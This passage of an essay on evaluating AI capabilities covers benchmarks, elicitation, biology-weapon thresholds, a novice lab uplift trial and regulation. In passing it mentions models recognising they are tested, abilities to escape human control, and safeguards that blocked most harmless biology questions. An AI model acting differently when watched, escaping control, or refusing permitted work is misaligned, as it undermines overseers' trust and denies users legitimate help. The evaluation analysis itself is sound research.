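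This benchmark fixes the outcome in advance, but research taste also includes deciding which outcome is worth improving. METR's employees were judging something closer to that decision when they rejected the models' test designs. Rapid progress on the part of research taste that the benchmark measures is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at choosing which outcome to improve.

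Todd also cites evidence from businesses that use AI. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026. Ken Griffin, the head of a large hedge fund, called most AI output "garbage" in January, but four months later he said that agents did work in hours or days that usually took highly trained staff weeks or months. Buyers have reasons to care about quality, but spending can also rise because prices are low or buyers are optimistic. METR's first programmer trial also shows that experienced people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

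The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because people compared finished work with a professional's. Its projects include animation and graphic design, where no program can check whether the result is good enough. An increase from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI improves only at mathematics and programming. However, each client had already decided what to make and supplied the files, so the index doesn't test whether AI can choose a worthwhile project.

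AI can stay the same number of years behind on one skill as the gap between that skill and another grows. Suppose its skill at checkable tasks doubles every year, going from 4 to 8 to 16, and its skill at open-ended tasks is always two years behind, going from 1 to 2 to 4. The gap then grows from 3 to 6 to 12. So Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right that the gap is growing, even if Todd is right that AI will soon be as good at open-ended work as it is at checkable work today.

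Researchers could check whether the delay is growing by recording when models first match qualified people on each kind of task, which would avoid comparing points on two different scales. If the delay were two years for tasks that models first mastered in 2025 and four years for those they mastered in 2026, progress on open-ended work would really be falling behind. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI suggest this might be happening, because the length of real tasks that models could complete grew more slowly than benchmark trends implied. However, the Remote Labor Index has risen rapidly, which is a reason to doubt it.

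### Objections to measuring real work

Real-work tests are expensive. At $150 a project, a full run of a model like Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index could cost up to $36,000, not including pay for the human evaluators. A multiple-choice benchmark costs far less and produces results the same day. The expense of real-work tests limits how many models researchers can test and discourages them from repeating runs to see how much the results vary.

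Such studies are also slow. METR collected the data for its first programmer trial between February and June 2025, and by the time a follow-up had run for half a year, working habits had changed so much that METR no longer trusted the design. A sound study of one model may be out of date for most readers by the time it appears, but it can still help check whether the benchmarks available at the time would have predicted its result.

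Small samples are a particular problem for claims about programmers, who differ in skill and experience. Adding tasks doesn't fully solve this. A trial with 16 people and 2,000 tasks would measure the effect on those 16 people precisely, but would still leave much doubt about the effect on programmers in general.

Human judges have different standards. One client might reject a ring because of its prongs while another wouldn't notice them, and a maintainer may refuse a good change as a matter of taste. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using several judges, hiding which work came from AI, and reporting how often the judges agree. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval also compare the AI's work with a fixed example, which helps keep the standard constant. Without an example, judges might expect more each year as AI improves.

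Uplift studies have a further difficulty because they measure a person and a system together. The same AI model might let a novice finish a task in half the time but slow an expert down by a tenth. Neither result measures the model's capability by itself, and a company could change its result by training its staff to use the model. Uplift could also stop being a meaningful measure as AI improves, because a system that can do the whole task alone leaves no human work to speed up.

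This mixture is useful to an employer deciding whether to buy an AI system for a team of experienced programmers, because the employer wants to know what the team will achieve with it, including the time they lose checking its mistakes. But the dispute about moving goalposts is usually about what the machine itself can do, and a slowdown among skilled people doesn't show that the machine lacks an ability. In METR's 2025 trial, the programmers had years of knowledge about their own projects that the AI tools did not have. A fairer test of the tools' own ability would have compared them with skilled programmers who were new to the same code.

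## What a failed test can show

An AI agent that fails to publish an app may lack the ability, but the cause may also be unclear instructions, a missing tool, a small budget or a tester who gave up early. If the agent succeeds, that proves it can publish an app with the tools and budget it had, even if it later fails.

A success shows that a system can do a task only if the scoring is sound. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks, which found that on one of them, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. When the scoring is sound, one success is enough. *How good is Mythos?* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. It became the first model to complete the simulation because at least one attempt got through every step.

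Repeated failures do set a limit of a kind. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. A system that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about 60% of cases. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit is 26% after ten failures, 3% after a hundred and 0.3% after a thousand. But it applies only to the conditions the evaluator used. A thousand attempts without a necessary tool do not show what the system would do with it.

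How much a failure counts for therefore depends on whether the test would have revealed the ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a system has some ability. A system with the ability would pass the test with probability s, and one without it would never pass. After a failure, the probability that the system has the ability is

p(1 − s)/(1 − ps)

| Chance that the test would reveal the ability (s) | Probability after a failure, starting from 50% | Probability after a failure, starting from 20% |
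|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% |

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, ranging from very weak if the test was careless to nearly conclusive if it was thorough. Evaluators rarely know s, the chance that a model with the ability would pass, but they can look for signs that it is low. For example, if human experts who have the ability also fail the test, a model's failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

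### Elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. A system is at least as capable as its best result so far, and it may do better under conditions nobody has tried.

In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the software around the model was changed to preserve its reasoning between moves and compress its long conversations. The model itself had not changed, so the lower score was not an upper limit on what it could do.

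Safeguards can also hide ability. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Earlier in the year, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. Its weights hadn't changed, but a program that screened requests was passing the hardest tasks to an older model.

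A refusal can look like inability too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports that refusals lowered scores on several biology tests. The company therefore ran those tests on an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or did worse than it could have. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes it harder to draw conclusions from their behaviour.

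Budget is the easiest condition to vary. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.1, questions a task in which Anthropic compared the model with 57 skilled people at analysing and designing RNA sequences. Each person had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost $50. A specialist's time would cost at least $300 at the review's estimated rate of $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources overall, and suspected that the model could have done better with more.

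They asked Anthropic either to raise the budget or to show how the score changes with it. Seeing how the score changes would be particularly informative. If a tenfold increase in budget barely moves the score, a further increase probably won't matter much. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

How hard testers should try to get the best performance from a system depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing software for its staff wants to know how well it will work in an ordinary set-up, so a score that took $10,000 of computing and a month of expert prompting would mislead the company. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has to consider what a determined and well-funded person could get the system to do, including with tools that don't exist yet.

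### Capability thresholds

A company advertising a model only has to show what it can do, but safety rules often require showing what it can't do. Several developers have adopted capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous abilities that call for extra protection once a model has them. To release a model without that protection, someone has to argue that it lacks those abilities.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

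Neither threshold is a number, so no test score can show directly that a model has crossed it. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its strongest models as if they had reached it and restricts access.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A revision can make a threshold clearer, stricter or looser. But a developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it is open to the same suspicion as a critic who rewrites a test after a machine passes. The best defence is to publish both wordings and say how the latest model would have done under each.

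Thresholds have become less decisive in practice. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests on Mythos Preview, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to the CB-2 threshold, even though it had judged that the model fell short of it. The post proposes warning levels below each threshold, tied to particular obstacles that a model helps people overcome. These would be easier to test than "stands in for a world-leading specialist" and would show how close a model was to the threshold.

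### Whether the tests are running out

For years, evaluators could argue that a model was not dangerous by showing that it failed at a task much easier than building a weapon, such as answering specialist questions about viruses. A model that couldn't do the easier task was unlikely to help much with building the weapon.

That argument no longer works for the leading models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, experts average 22%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Passing these tests removes the evidence that a model was safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the tests leave out most of what makes a weapon hard to build.

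Tests of other abilities have also become too easy to show what a model can't do. By early 2026, the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate a junior researcher's job could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4.6. The model also succeeded on so much of METR's task suite that the results put no useful upper limit on its time horizon. Some evaluators expect that by mid-2027 no benchmark written in 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in a leading model.

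One reply is to write harder tests, but this is expensive. If METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and timed two people on each, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $480,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The new tests might not stay hard for long, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It recommends paying organisations outside the AI companies to keep producing new ones.

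Another reply is to ask experts. When the tests for Opus 4.6 ran out, Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Experts can consider things that no benchmark covers, but outsiders have reason to be wary when a company surveys its own staff about its product.

Experts also disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to plan catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could supply). Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. Each expert rated a different working session, so they may have been judging different evidence. Even so, a panel of three is a weak basis for such an important decision. Caban proposes that when scores determine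 whether a system is released, agreement between raters should be at least 0.80 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The third reply is to stop predicting from tests what people could do with a model and to try it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

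The five tasks ranged from handling a pipette to producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Together they modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

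The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

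The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the first group would have reversed it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore cannot rule out that language models cut people's chances of success to about a quarter, or that they more than doubled them.

The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the earlier formula, s was 0.36, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against an effect of that size.

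Other results slightly favour the models. People with access to them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of them reached the step. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Overall, the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, though probably not enormously.

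Those models had already beaten experts on biology benchmarks, so the trial is strong evidence that a benchmark score can overstate what a novice will achieve in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that some of the skill is easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another possible explanation is that participants did not use the models well enough to get their best answers. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use of the same kind would probably not have changed much.

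The user's skill seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment reported by OpenAI, GPT-5 repeatedly revised a procedure for copying DNA while scientists tested each version and returned the results. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original. In the trial, which gave participants GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and novices struggled to notice these errors. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that the result for novices also applies to trained people.

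But expertise doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of a biological threat that was not yet public. Those who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not significantly more accurate than those who used web search. The Claude group had only ten people, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

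The trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to systems with better tools built around the models. Developers had also replaced the tested models by the time the study was published in February 2026. The trial can still serve as a baseline. If someone repeated it with the same tasks, similar participants and current models, the change in success rates would show whether the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory performance is closing. To detect a modest effect, they would need more participants or tasks that more people can finish.

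### Claude Mythos 5.2 and biology

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November 2026, it judged that the model had not reached CB-2. It also released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, to approved organisations.

Anthropic had already called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. To support its conclusion on Mythos 5.1, it cited the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The outside reviewers agreed, but were concerned that Anthropic had apparently not asked any third party to check the biology assessment, although it had done so for the risk of models acting on their own.

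For 5.2, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on research problems with the model, and independent measures of success were again scarce. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
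- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.
- The model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work and cited papers of little relevance.

The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion. The time estimates are evidence against it, since the amount of work the model saves has nearly doubled. Anthropic weighed both and decided that the model's poor judgment still kept it below the threshold.

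Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and describes such assessments as data-gathering followed by "vibes". Each model is a modest improvement on the last, so no single release looks like the moment to act. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

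His doubt is well founded, because the conclusion rests on flaws that a good user might correct. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A better scaffold might also catch errors, as a second agent did when it criticised the first agent's freelance work on the Remote Labor Index. Before it tests the next model, Anthropic could answer part of the objection by stating what feasibility score or number of days saved would change its decision.

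A developer can also act without knowing whether a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it does, and safeguards would prevent the resulting harm. The safeguards are worth having if that harm is more than 20 times their cost. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it restricted the 5.1 models' help with sensitive biology even though it had judged them below CB-2.

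When a model's dangers are hard to measure, safeguards can block people with legitimate work to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model for other uses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but kept them for areas such as virology and toxicology. With a better measure of the danger, Anthropic might have blocked far fewer harmless questions from the start.

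### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict its sale and fine the developer.

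The Act sets one prominent numerical threshold, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The amount of computation used in training is an unreliable guide to particular abilities. For the abilities themselves, the Act and its code of practice mostly set out a procedure. The code asks developers to define their own levels of risk and to put at least as much effort into elicitation as a realistic misuser would. California's law on frontier AI similarly requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use, but does not set those thresholds.

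Existing benchmarks would not fill the gap. Caban cites a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities the EU's rules address. Of the relevant questions, 61.6% tested whether models make things up and 31.2% tested whether they perform reliably. None tested the abilities a system would need to escape human control, such as copying itself or developing AI on its own. The study covered public benchmarks. Developers have private tests for some of these abilities, but outsiders can't use them to check a developer's claims.

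In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Under its AI Risk Management Framework, organisations should choose suitable measures for the most important risks and record any risks they can't measure. This is also a procedure, but it is useful here because a developer who followed it would have to say "we could not tell" instead of presenting a failed test as reassurance. NIST's 2026 work on statistical models does provide a measure of uncertainty. It can show how much a score might differ on similar questions, but not whether those questions are relevant to danger.

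The International AI Safety Report 2026 is meant to summarise evidence for governments, so it imposes no requirements. It describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It also says that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

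Even where developers follow these procedures, their results are hard to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across the leading models. Evaluators differed in the attacks they considered, the number of attempts they allowed and how they judged the results. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting it with the result. A regulator could require this now, and it would at least help readers distinguish a model that failed ten times from one that failed a thousand times.
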